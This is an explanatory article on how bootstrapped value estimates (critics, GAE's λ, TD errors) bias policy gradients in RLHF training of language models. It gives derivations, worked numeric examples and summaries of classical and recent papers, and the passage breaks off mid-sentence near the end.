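# Bias from bootstrapped value estimates in reinforcement learning from human feedback

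## What are rewards, values and bootstrapping in the training of a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a separate network learns to predict their judgements as a numerical score (the reward), and the language model is then adjusted so that its responses score higher. The score arrives only when a response is complete, which may be hundreds of tokens after the choice that made the response good or bad (a token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one). Some training systems therefore add a value model, another network that estimates from a half-written response how well it will eventually score. This estimate is called the value. Bootstrapping means using the value in place of the score that has not yet arrived. It makes the training signal less noisy, but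 it also lets the value model's errors affect what the language model learns.

### From comparisons to an objective

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline, which it credits to Ziegler and colleagues, as having three stages. First, developers take a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and fine-tune it on prompts paired with responses, typically written by hand. This supervised model is the starting point for the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token.

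Next comes the reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a complete response and outputs one number. Its training data are comparisons: a prompt $x$, a response $y_+$ that a person preferred, and a response $y_-$ that the person rejected. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that predates language models by decades. The model ties the probability of a preference to the gap between two scores:

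$$P(y_+ \text{ preferred to } y_-) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_+) - r_\phi(x,y_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model and $\phi$ are its adjustable parameters. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores 2 higher than the other has about an 88% chance of being preferred. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the observed preference, so it is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change the fit. A single score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of another response to the same prompt.

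Developers then freeze the reward model and begin the reinforcement learning proper. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

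The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, taken over prompts $x$ from a data set $D$ and over responses $y$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$ samples. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the policy with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away. One can fold the penalty into the reward and treat a response as earning

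$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become twice as likely as the starting model to write some response, that response loses about 0.07 from its score. Ahmadian and colleagues call this penalty crucial, because optimising the reward model without it makes the text less coherent. The reward model only estimates what people want, so optimising hard against it can raise the score while quality stalls or falls, which researchers call reward overoptimisation.

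The reward does not have to come from a learned model. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can compare the language model's final answer with the correct one and give a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This is called a verifiable reward, and the same training algorithms work with either source. Much of the recent evidence about bootstrapping comes from tasks of this sort, where human preferences do not affect the score.

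### Writing as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, a learner repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. For a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The next state is the old one with the new token appended. This transition is deterministic, whereas a robot that sends the same command to its motors twice may end up in two different positions. Once the prompt is fixed, all the randomness in a response comes from the policy's sampling.

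Rewards are sparse. The reward model's score arrives with the special token that ends the response, and earlier tokens earn nothing except their own share of the drift penalty, which splits neatly into one term per token because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The return from a given point is the total reward from there to the end:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. Many applications of reinforcement learning discount later rewards by a factor below 1. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, explains why language-model training normally does not: the score concerns the response as a whole, so there is no principled reason to give its early tokens less weight. Leaving the drift penalty aside, this makes the return the same number at every token of a response,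 namely the final score. A response with one bad sentence and nine good ones yields a single figure, with no indication of where the bad sentence was.

The value function offers something finer. It is the true expected return from a partial response if the current policy finishes it:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid s_t\big]$$

Suppose the policy is halfway through an arithmetic problem with a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and ignore the drift penalty. The next token will be a multiplication sign or a division sign, and the policy writes each half the time. It reaches the correct answer in 80% of samples after a multiplication sign and in 20% after a division sign. The value of the partial response is therefore 0.5 before the choice and either 0.8 or 0.2 after it. The advantage of a token is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour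 at the same point, so multiplication has an advantage of +0.3 and division has an advantage of −0.3. These figures depend on the policy. If training raises the probability of the multiplication sign to 90%, the value of the same partial response before the choice rises to 0.74.

Developers can't compute a language model's value function exactly, because that would require averaging over all possible continuations. Instead, they train a value model, also called a critic, to approximate it. In PPO, the best-known algorithm that uses one, the value model is an additional copy of the language model that outputs a number at each token instead of a probability for each word. Developers train it alongside the policy, so its target keeps moving as each update to the policy changes the true values.

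The value error is the difference between the value model's estimate and the true expected return under the reward used in training. The reward error is the difference between the reward model's score and the score that the people it represents would give on reflection. The two are separate, so a value model with no value error could still pass on all of the reward model's mistakes.

### Turning returns into updates

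The algorithms in this field are policy gradient methods. They sample responses from the policy and then make each sampled token more likely or less likely, in proportion to how good it turned out to be. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, list several equivalent forms of the rule, of which this one is the most useful here:

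$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

$J(\theta)$ is the expected return, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to change the parameters to increase the quantity that follows it. The second factor in the sum is therefore the change that makes token $a_t$ more likely, and the advantage $A^\pi$ determines the size and sign of that change. The formula uses the true advantage, which is as unavailable as the true value. Algorithms differ largely in what they substitute for it.

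The simplest substitute is the Monte Carlo return, which is the return observed in a finished sample, with no part of it estimated. On its own, it works poorly in the arithmetic example. One in five responses with a division sign reaches the right answer, and these push the probability of division up with a weight of 1, while the failures have a return of 0 and don't push it down. It helps to subtract a baseline, a quantity that does not depend on the action being judged. With a baseline of 0.5, the successes count +0.5 and the failures −0.5, so across many samples they average −0.3, exactly the advantage of the division sign. Subtracting a baseline changes how much the updates scatter around the expected update, but it leaves the expected update itself unchanged. This is because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so a constant push applied to every token, weighted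 by how often the policy samples it, cancels out.

Four algorithms recur in the literature:

- REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, multiplies by the sampled return minus a simple baseline, such as a moving average of past rewards.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average score of the others as the baseline for each.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also compares several responses to one prompt, subtracting the group's average score and dividing by its standard deviation.
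- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a value model, uses it to estimate a separate advantage for each token, and limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy.

Of these methods, only PPO needs a learned value model, which adds considerably to memory use. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference copy, the reward model and the value model, or critic. Lambert points out that RLOO and the usual form of GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage. A weak sentence in a good response is therefore reinforced as much as the strong ones. One can go further and treat the entire response as a single action, which leaves no intermediate states to value.

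### Learning from a later guess

The idea of learning from estimates is much older than language models. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, traced the earliest well-known use to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of one board position towards its evaluation of the next. Sutton gave this family of methods its first formal theory and explained it with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. The forecaster puts the chance at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learning method compares Monday's forecast with Saturday's actual weather. A temporal-difference method compares it with Tuesday's forecast and raises the prediction for days that resemble Monday before Saturday's weather is known.

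Sutton used a board game to explain how a "biased and potentially inaccurate subsequent prediction" could be better to learn from than the real outcome. A player reaches a position never seen before, moves from there to a position that long experience shows to be lost 90% of the time, and then happens to win. A method that learns from outcomes credits the new position with a win. A temporal-difference method marks it as a bad position, which is the sounder conclusion, since the win owed more to luck than to the position. The example assumes that the 90% figure is right, as Sutton acknowledged. He also noted that the method fails if the bad position leads to defeat except when the player arrives from the new one, because the later estimate is then misleading. In text, the state contains everything written so far, so two different routes never lead to the same state. However, a value model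 may still assign similar numbers to two passages that differ in some way that matters, which recreates the problem.

A small experiment supported the argument. A marker starts in the middle of a row of seven squares and moves left or right at random until it reaches one end. The task is to predict, from each square, the chance that it will finish on the right. Sutton trained predictors on 100 sets of ten such walks, using a parameter λ that runs from 0, which adjusts each prediction only toward the next one, to 1, which adjusts it toward the actual outcome. Every setting below 1 that he tried gave more accurate predictions than a setting of 1. The best setting was 0 when the predictor saw each set repeatedly until its predictions settled, and about 0.3 when it saw each set once. The conditions were favorable, however, because the predictor stored a separate number for each square and could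 in principle get all of them right. A value network for text has to share its parameters across far more partial responses than it could store separately.

Sutton used the word "bootstrapping" for building new estimates on earlier ones. This differs from the statistical bootstrap, which draws repeated samples, with replacement, from a single data set to judge how much an estimate would vary.

In language-model training, bootstrapping can enter at two points. The value model may learn from its own later estimates, much as the forecaster does, and the policy may learn from the value model's estimates. Only the second lets value errors affect the policy directly. If the policy writes a multiplication sign in the arithmetic example, a Monte Carlo method finishes the response and uses the final 1 or 0. A one-step bootstrapped method instead takes the value model's estimate just after the sign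 and subtracts its estimate just before, regardless of how the response ends. An error in the estimate after the sign goes into the update, because that estimate replaces the rest of the return. The estimate before the sign is a baseline, and an error in it does not change the update on average. PPO normally blends the two methods through generalised advantage estimation (GAE), whose λ plays a similar role to Sutton's.

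### Bias and variance

The bias of an estimate is its average error over repeated samples, and its variance measures its scatter around its own average. After the multiplication sign, the true expected return is 0.8. A single Monte Carlo return is 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.8 and has no bias, but each sample is off by 0.2 or 0.8, and the variance is 0.16. Suppose the value model, held fixed for now, outputs 0.7. That estimate has no variance and a bias of −0.1.

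For a single sample, the value model is more accurate: its squared error is 0.01, against an average of 0.16 for the Monte Carlo return. Averaging several Monte Carlo returns divides their variance by the number of samples, so the two methods have the same expected squared error at 16 responses. With 100 responses, the Monte Carlo average is typically off by about 0.04, while the value model's error stays at 0.1 however many responses the policy writes, unless further training corrects it. Schulman and colleagues called bias "more pernicious" than variance because, even with unlimited samples, a biased gradient can keep training from converging or lead it to a poor policy that is not even a local optimum.

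## How does bootstrapping lower variance, and where does the bias come from?

In the arithmetic example, the value model's estimate replaced everything that followed the multiplication sign. An algorithm can also let the policy write more tokens before the estimate takes over, or average over several such cut-off points. All of these methods use the same building block, the temporal-difference error (TD error):

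$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is the value model's estimate of the true value $V^\pi$, and it is set to 0 once the response has ended. Apart from the drift penalty, only the last token receives a reward, so the TD error at any earlier token is the change in the value model's estimate when that token appears. At the last token, the TD error is the final score minus the last estimate.

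### From one step to many

Adding $k$ consecutive TD errors gives the k-step advantage estimate. Each intermediate value enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\delta_{t+l} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

The $k$-step advantage estimate is the reward observed over $k$ steps, plus the value model's estimate of the remaining reward, minus its estimate at the start. Suppose a response has three tokens left, the value model's estimates before them are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, and the final score is 1. The TD errors are +0.3, −0.2 and +0.4. For the first token, the one-step estimate is 0.3, the two-step estimate is 0.1, and the three-step estimate is 0.5, which is the final score minus the first value estimate.

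GAE averages over every possible $k$, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each extra step. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give the form for a response with $D$ tokens left, which looks like this without discounting:

$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{k=1}^{D} c_k\,\hat A_t^{(k)}, \qquad c_k = (1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1} \text{ for } k<D, \qquad c_D = \lambda^{D-1}$$

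The final term uses the whole observed return and takes whatever weight remains, so the weights sum to 1. A TD error $l$ steps ahead appears in every estimate longer than $l$ steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. The mixture therefore simplifies to

$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l=0}^{D-1}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

With λ = 0.9, the three-token example gives 0.3 − 0.18 + 0.324, or about 0.44. With λ = 0, only the first TD error counts. With λ = 1, every TD error has full weight and the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving $G_t - V(s_t)$, the Monte Carlo return minus a baseline.

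The original formula also contains a discount factor γ. Schulman and colleagues point out that γ below 1 biases the gradient even if the value model is perfect, whereas λ below 1 does so only if the value model is wrong. Language models are usually trained without discounting, so only λ can introduce bias in this way.

### Where the noise goes

After the multiplication sign in the earlier example, the policy succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose the next token leads half the time to a partial response with a true value of 0.9 and half the time to one with a true value of 0.7. The Monte Carlo return has a variance of 0.16, of which 0.01 comes from which partial response follows and 0.15 comes from everything after that. A two-step estimate with a perfect value model replaces everything after the next token with its average outcome, so its variance is only 0.01. A one-step estimate has no variance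 once the multiplication sign is chosen, because the sign determines the next state.

The same accounting works for GAE. If the value model is exact, every TD error after the first averages zero whatever the policy has written so far, and the errors at different steps are uncorrelated. The variance of the estimate for a given token is then

$$\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta_{t+1}) + \lambda^4\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta_{t+2}) + \lambda^6\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta_{t+3}) + \dots$$

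With λ = 0.95, a TD error 50 tokens later contributes less than 1% of its own variance. Schulman and colleagues describe this as moving the effect of an action forward in time. An exact value function reflects the whole effect of a token as soon as the token appears, so later TD errors are only noise with respect to that token, and shrinking them adds no bias. An inexact value model reflects only part of the effect at first and leaves the rest to later TD errors, where a λ below 1 shrinks it along with the noise.

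A learned value model doesn't guarantee lower variance either. If its estimates fluctuate arbitrarily from one token to the next, those fluctuations carry over into a k-step estimate. Usually, though, the outcome of a whole response is far noisier than the model's estimate, and the noise grows with the response's length. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues bound the variance of a simple Monte Carlo gradient by a constant times the number of tokens, assuming that the mean squared size of the gradient of a single token's log-probability doesn't grow with length. The actual variance may grow more slowly than this upper bound.

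### The bias formula

The policy gradient multiplies each advantage by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which statisticians call the score function (it has nothing to do with the reward model's score). To find the bias from a k-step estimate, write the value model's output as the true value plus the value error, $V(s) = V^\pi(s) + e(s)$. The estimate then splits into a part with true values and a part with errors:

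$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \Big[r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + V^\pi(s_{t+k}) - V^\pi(s_t)\Big] + e(s_{t+k}) - e(s_t)$$

The bracket equals the true advantage $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ when averaged over the ways the policy might continue after token $a_t$. The bracket therefore contributes the exact gradient, and any bias must come from the two errors.

The error at the current state, $e(s_t)$, contributes nothing. It is the same number whichever token the policy picks, so it comes outside the sum over tokens:

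$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)}\big[e(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big] = e(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_\theta(a|s)} = e(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s) = e(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The proof never uses the size of $e(s)$, so it holds however wrong the value model is. This leaves only the error $k$ steps ahead:

$$\text{bias of the k-step gradient} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t e(s_{t+k})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\right]$$

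where $e$ is 0 at any point past the end of the response. The same value model is thus harmless as a baseline and harmful only as a stand-in for the future, where its error can depend on the token under judgement and the policy learns from that error as if it were reward. For GAE, the bias is the same expression with $e(s_{t+k})$ replaced by a weighted sum of the errors ahead, in which the error $k$ steps ahead has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. At λ = 1 all of these weights are 0.

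The formula implies that errors in the value model matter only if the expected error differs between possible next tokens. If the estimate is 0.2 too high after every possible token, the error cancels for the same reason a baseline does. No estimate follows the token that ends the response, so that token has no such error. A value model that is uniformly too optimistic therefore makes one-step bootstrapping favour tokens that continue the response over the token that ends it.

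Increasing $k$ does not always reduce the bias. Schulman and colleagues argue that the bias generally shrinks as $k$ grows because discounting gives the distant estimate less weight, but this does not apply when γ is 1. The bias may still shrink if a token's effect on later value errors fades, or if the response ends within $k$ steps. In text, however, every earlier token stays in the state, so its effect can persist. Suppose a value model overrates any answer that opens with a confident phrase, for as long as that phrase is in the state. A 100-step estimate for the phrase would be about as biased as a one-step estimate, unless the response had finished by then.

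### Two tokens and a wrong forecast

Suppose the policy must begin its response with token A or token B. Responses that start with A succeed with probability 0.6, and those that start with B succeed with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The value model, which stays fixed in this example, estimates the chance of success as 0.5 after A and 0.7 after B. Its errors are −0.1 and +0.2, so it wrongly ranks B above A.

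A Monte Carlo comparison needs a lot of data to find the right order. With $n$ responses for each token, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4 + 0.5\times0.5}{n}} = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt n}$$

At $n = 196$ the standard error is 0.05, so the true gap of 0.1 is two standard errors. B still gets the higher estimate in about 2% of such comparisons, and in about 14% with 49 responses each. One-step bootstrapping has no sampling noise in its estimate of either token, because the token determines the next state and the value model assigns that state a fixed number. It ranks B higher every time, and more data of the same kind won't change that.

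The gradients can be worked out too. Let one parameter θ control the choice, with $\pi(A) = \sigma(\theta)$, and start at θ = 0, where both tokens have probability one half. The score function is then +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the true gradient is 0.025, a push towards A. Suppose the value model gives the prompt itself a value of 0.6. If the policy samples A, the one-step advantage is −0.1 and the update is −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05. If it samples B, the advantage is +0.1 and the update is 0.1 × −0.5 = −0.05. Every sample pushes towards B by the same amount. The bias formula accounts for the whole difference from the true gradient:

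$$0.5\times0.5\times(-0.1) + 0.5\times(-0.5)\times0.2 = -0.075$$

With λ = 1, the same wrong estimates don't cause this problem. The first token's advantage is now the observed outcome minus 0.6, and the estimate of 0.7 after B is used only as the baseline for the second token. Responses that start with B succeed half the time, so this baseline is 0.2 too high and their second tokens get an average advantage of −0.2. The error lowers the advantage of every possible second token by the same amount, so its effects on the policy update cancel on average when each token is weighted by how often the policy samples it.

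A poor baseline still increases variance. If the value model had assigned the prompt a value of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the expected Monte Carlo gradient would have stayed at 0.025, but the variance of each response's contribution would have risen by nearly half.

Wei and colleagues write the expected squared error of a gradient estimate as its squared bias plus its variance divided by the number of responses in the batch. By this measure, the one-step and Monte Carlo gradients in the two-token example are equally accurate with 11 responses. With fewer, the one-step gradient is closer to the true gradient on average, even though it always points the wrong way. The Monte Carlo gradient points the wrong way in more than a third of batches of 11, and less often in larger batches. Squared error alone therefore doesn't show which estimate is safer to follow. Wei and colleagues instead compare the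 directions of gradients, partly because their size has little effect on the updates popular optimisers make.

### What the classical theorems guarantee

The trade-off between bias and variance was an informal argument for years before anyone proved a bound. Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, did so for the training of the value estimates themselves. Their policy stays fixed, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 applies. A table holds a separate estimate for every state. In each phase, the algorithm collects $n$ fresh trajectories from every state and replaces the old estimates with averages of k-step returns. If $\Delta_j$ is the largest error at any state after phase $j$, then with probability at least $1-q$

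$$\Delta_j \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\log(k/q)}{n}} + \gamma^k\Delta_{j-1}$$

The first term comes from random variation in the $k$ observed rewards, and the second is the remaining old error. With γ = 0.9, one-step updates multiply the square root by 1 and keep 90% of the old error, while ten-step updates multiply the square root by about 6.5 and keep 35%. Long look-aheads should therefore improve bad estimates quickly but end up less accurate, which suggests starting with a large $k$ and reducing it. Kearns and Singh saw the same pattern in a simulation of five states arranged in a ring, with fixed rewards of +1 and −1 at two of them.

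Little of this carries over directly to a language model. When γ is 1, the factor before the square root becomes $k$ and the old error passes through undiminished, so the bound no longer shows that errors shrink. In practice, the real score at the end of a response anchors the estimates, but the theorem doesn't take that into account. It is also impossible to collect fresh samples from every partial response.

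A value model with fewer parameters than there are states raises a further problem, because it may be unable to represent the true values at all. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, studied estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features. They assumed a discounted process that runs forever, can reach every state from every other, doesn't cycle with a fixed period, and supplies its own states as training data. Under these and some technical conditions, temporal-difference learning converges. At λ = 1 it converges to the best approximation the features allow, where "best" means the smallest squared error, weighted by how often the process visits each state. At lower λ it generally converges somewhere else, and the analysis bounds the damage:

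$$\|V_{\text{limit}} - V^\pi\| \le \frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\min_w\|V_w - V^\pi\|$$

With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 1 at λ = 1, about 6 at λ = 0.95 and 100 at λ = 0. The bound describes the worst case, and the real error may be much smaller. For any λ below 1, the factor grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the bound doesn't limit the error in the undiscounted setting. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also showed that learning can diverge if the training states don't come from the process itself, or if the estimates are a nonlinear function of the parameters. They called their nonlinear example somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks would behave that way.

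There is one case in which an imperfect learned value leaves the policy gradient exactly right. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, considered a model $f_w(s,a)$ of the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$, whose true value is $Q^\pi(s,a)$. They required two things. The weights $w$ must have settled at a least-squares fit to the true returns under the current policy, and the model must be compatible with the policy, meaning that

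$$\nabla_w f_w(s,a) = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$$

At a least-squares optimum, the leftover error is uncorrelated with the gradient of the model. Compatibility makes that gradient equal to the score function, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_w(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big] = 0$$

This is the one-step bias formula set to zero. In a language model, the token fixes the next state, so the value model's estimate after a token plays the role of $f_w$. The compatible model may be wrong about many tokens, but its errors add no bias to the policy gradient. The forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 fail this test because their errors line up exactly with the choice between A and B. Konda and Tsitsiklis independently reached a very similar result, as Sutton and colleagues acknowledged.

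PPO doesn't meet these conditions. The compatible model needs one weight for every policy parameter, which means billions for a language model, and it may have to be linear in the score function. It must also be refitted to its optimum after each policy change. PPO's value network has its own features and is trained for only a limited number of steps towards a moving target. The theorem proves that a biased value estimate doesn't always bias the gradient, but it doesn't guarantee an unbiased gradient with the value models that developers train.

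### What "unbiased at λ = 1" leaves out

The proof for baselines depends on the baseline not changing with the token under judgement. It can use information $z$ that the policy never sees, as long as $z$ and the token are independent given the text so far. The average then splits into a product, one factor of which is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\mid s_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t,z)\mid s_t\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\mid s_t\big] = 0$$

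In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) used this freedom to give the value model either a reference answer or the other responses to the same prompt with their rewards. They trained a language model with verifiable rewards on general reasoning puzzles, predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and Sudoku. All runs used λ = 1, so the extra information was meant to help only by reducing noise. In all four comparisons, the value model with extra information led to the highest training reward. On the program task, an ordinary value baseline did slightly worse than a simple group average. The smaller differences are uncertain because each setting had two or three runs, but the results fit the view that an inaccurate baseline slows learning even when it adds no bias.

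A baseline breaks the condition if it uses information from the rest of the same response. In the two-token example, if the value model computed the first token's baseline with that token as input, it would subtract 0.6 from outcomes after A and 0.5 from outcomes after B, leaving no difference to learn from. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* because they predict the baseline from the policy's internal activations, including those produced while it generates the response. They therefore sample two responses to each prompt and compute each one's baseline from the other.

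The order of updates can also introduce bias. Schulman and colleagues update the policy before refitting the value model on the same batch. If they refitted the value model first and it fitted the batch perfectly, every TD error would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

GRPO also breaks the condition, since each response's own reward is part of the group average that GRPO subtracts. For a group of $K$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$ and average $\bar R$,

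$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{K-1}{K}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\right)$$

The term in brackets is the RLOO advantage, which does not have this bias. GRPO's advantage is 12.5% smaller than RLOO's with eight responses per prompt and 50% smaller with two. If every prompt has the same number of responses, this scaling changes the size of the step but not its direction.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation does change the direction of the gradient, because it weights prompts differently, so the result no longer estimates the gradient of average reward. If the reward is 1 or 0, the standard deviation is about 0.5 on a prompt that the policy solves half the time and about 0.3 on one that it solves 90% of the time. Dividing by these values increases the easier prompt's advantages by about two-thirds relative to the other's.

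PPO also distorts the gradient, whatever the value of λ. It usually takes several steps on one batch and multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it. PPO then discards part of the gradient by ignoring improvements that move this ratio beyond a limit, commonly 20% from 1. For example, a token with a positive advantage that started at 10% adds nothing more to the gradient from that batch once its probability passes 12%.

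The ratio only partly corrects for stale samples. It adjusts for the changed probability of the current token, but the text before that token and the return after it still reflect the older policy. Some implementations also divide each response's contribution by its length, so a token in a 1,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token response. An exact value model would not remove any of these effects.

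## What does a policy pursue when its value estimates are wrong?

The bias formula describes a single update. The policy that results from many updates depends on how much of each token's advantage comes from the value model rather than the real reward. This share changes with the token's position, so value errors affect the beginning of a long response far more than its end.

### How much of the real reward reaches a token

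Suppose a response receives a single reward $R$ at its last token, and $D$ tokens remain, counting the one under judgement. Collecting the terms of the GAE formula gives

$$\hat A_t = -V(s_t) + \sum_{k=1}^{D-1}(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}\,V(s_{t+k}) + \lambda^{D-1}R$$

Apart from the baseline $V(s_t)$, the value estimates at later tokens have a combined weight of $1-\lambda^{D-1}$, and the real reward has the remaining $\lambda^{D-1}$. That last weight shrinks quickly as the response gets longer:

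| λ | 20 tokens left | 100 tokens left | 1,000 tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.006 | 6 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

The first row is the usual setting in RLHF, according to *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a study of a language model trained on competition mathematics with a verifiable reward. The paper traces this default to simulated robots and video games, where rewards accumulate along the way and returns are noisy. With λ = 0.95, the final score has almost no direct effect on the update for the first token of a 1,000-token response, because more than 95% of the weight falls on the value estimates at the next 60 tokens.

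The score can still affect early tokens indirectly, because developers train the value model on real outcomes. If they fit it to Monte Carlo returns, the final score enters every token's target at full weight. If they build its targets with λ = 0.95, the score has the same tiny weight in an early token's target as in the table, and information about the outcome spreads back to early tokens only over many rounds of training. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend λ = 1 for the value model's targets and a lower λ for the policy.

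They also argue that computing advantages with an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. This is too strong, because their derivation removes only the current value estimate, and errors in later estimates can still bias the gradient unless λ is 1. Training the value model on Monte Carlo returns may reduce those errors, but the policy still learns from any that remain. Venkatraman and colleagues are more cautious, and argue that language-model training should generally avoid a lower λ because of this bias.

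### When the better token loses

The two-token example, with success rates of 0.6 after A and 0.5 after B, shows how large the real reward's weight must be. Let every response have $D$ tokens, and let the value model's estimate stay at 0.5 all the way along a response that starts with A and at 0.7 all the way along one that starts with B. Write $w = \lambda^{D-1}$ for the weight of the real reward. The expected advantage of the first token, before subtracting the shared baseline, is

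$$\text{A: } 0.5(1-w) + 0.6w \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.7(1-w) + 0.5w$$

A leads B by $0.3w - 0.2$, which is positive only if $w$ exceeds 2/3. This requires λ to be above about 0.956 for a 10-token response, 0.9959 for 100 tokens and 0.9996 for 1,000. At λ = 0.95, A leads only in responses of up to 8 tokens, and at 100 tokens B leads by 0.198, close to its lead of 0.2 under pure one-step bootstrapping.

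Smaller errors are easier to overcome. If the value model rated B only 0.02 higher, the real reward would need a weight above 1/6, which λ above about 0.982 would give in a 100-token response. In general, if the value model rates the worse token higher by $g$ and the better token's true lead is $d$, the real reward's weight must exceed $g/(g+d)$. The hardest cases are those with a small true lead, where even a modest error raises the required weight to nearly 1.

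The condition also depends on the assumption that the estimates never change during the response. Suppose instead that they are wrong for the first $m$ tokens after the choice and correct from then on. On average, correct later estimates carry the same information as the real reward, so the condition becomes $\lambda^m > 2/3$, whatever the length of the response. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the estimates must become correct within about seven tokens. That may be enough for an error that shows up within the same phrase, but is unlikely to be enough for a wrong assumption in a proof that leads to a contradiction 300 tokens later.

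One remedy is to raise λ with the length of the response. Wei and colleagues use a rule of this kind from an earlier method called VAPO:

$$\lambda(H) = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

where $H$ is the length and α sets how lightly the policy relies on the value model. In a long response, the real reward's weight at the first token then settles near $e^{-1/\alpha}$ instead of vanishing. The three settings they tried, α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, give weights of about 0.000045, 0.14 and 0.51. All three fall short of 2/3, so B would still win in a long version of the example, which needs α above about 2.5. The example's errors are invented, of course, and a value model with smaller errors would need less correction.

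### When a constant error changes the length

If a value model overestimates every state's value by the same amount, one-step bootstrapping favours continuing a response over ending it, because only the target for continuing includes an overestimated value. With GAE, the size of this effect depends on λ and on how many tokens remain.

Suppose every estimate before the end is too high by $c$. The baseline lowers the advantage by $c$, and the later estimates raise it by $c(1-\lambda^{D-1})$, so the net change is

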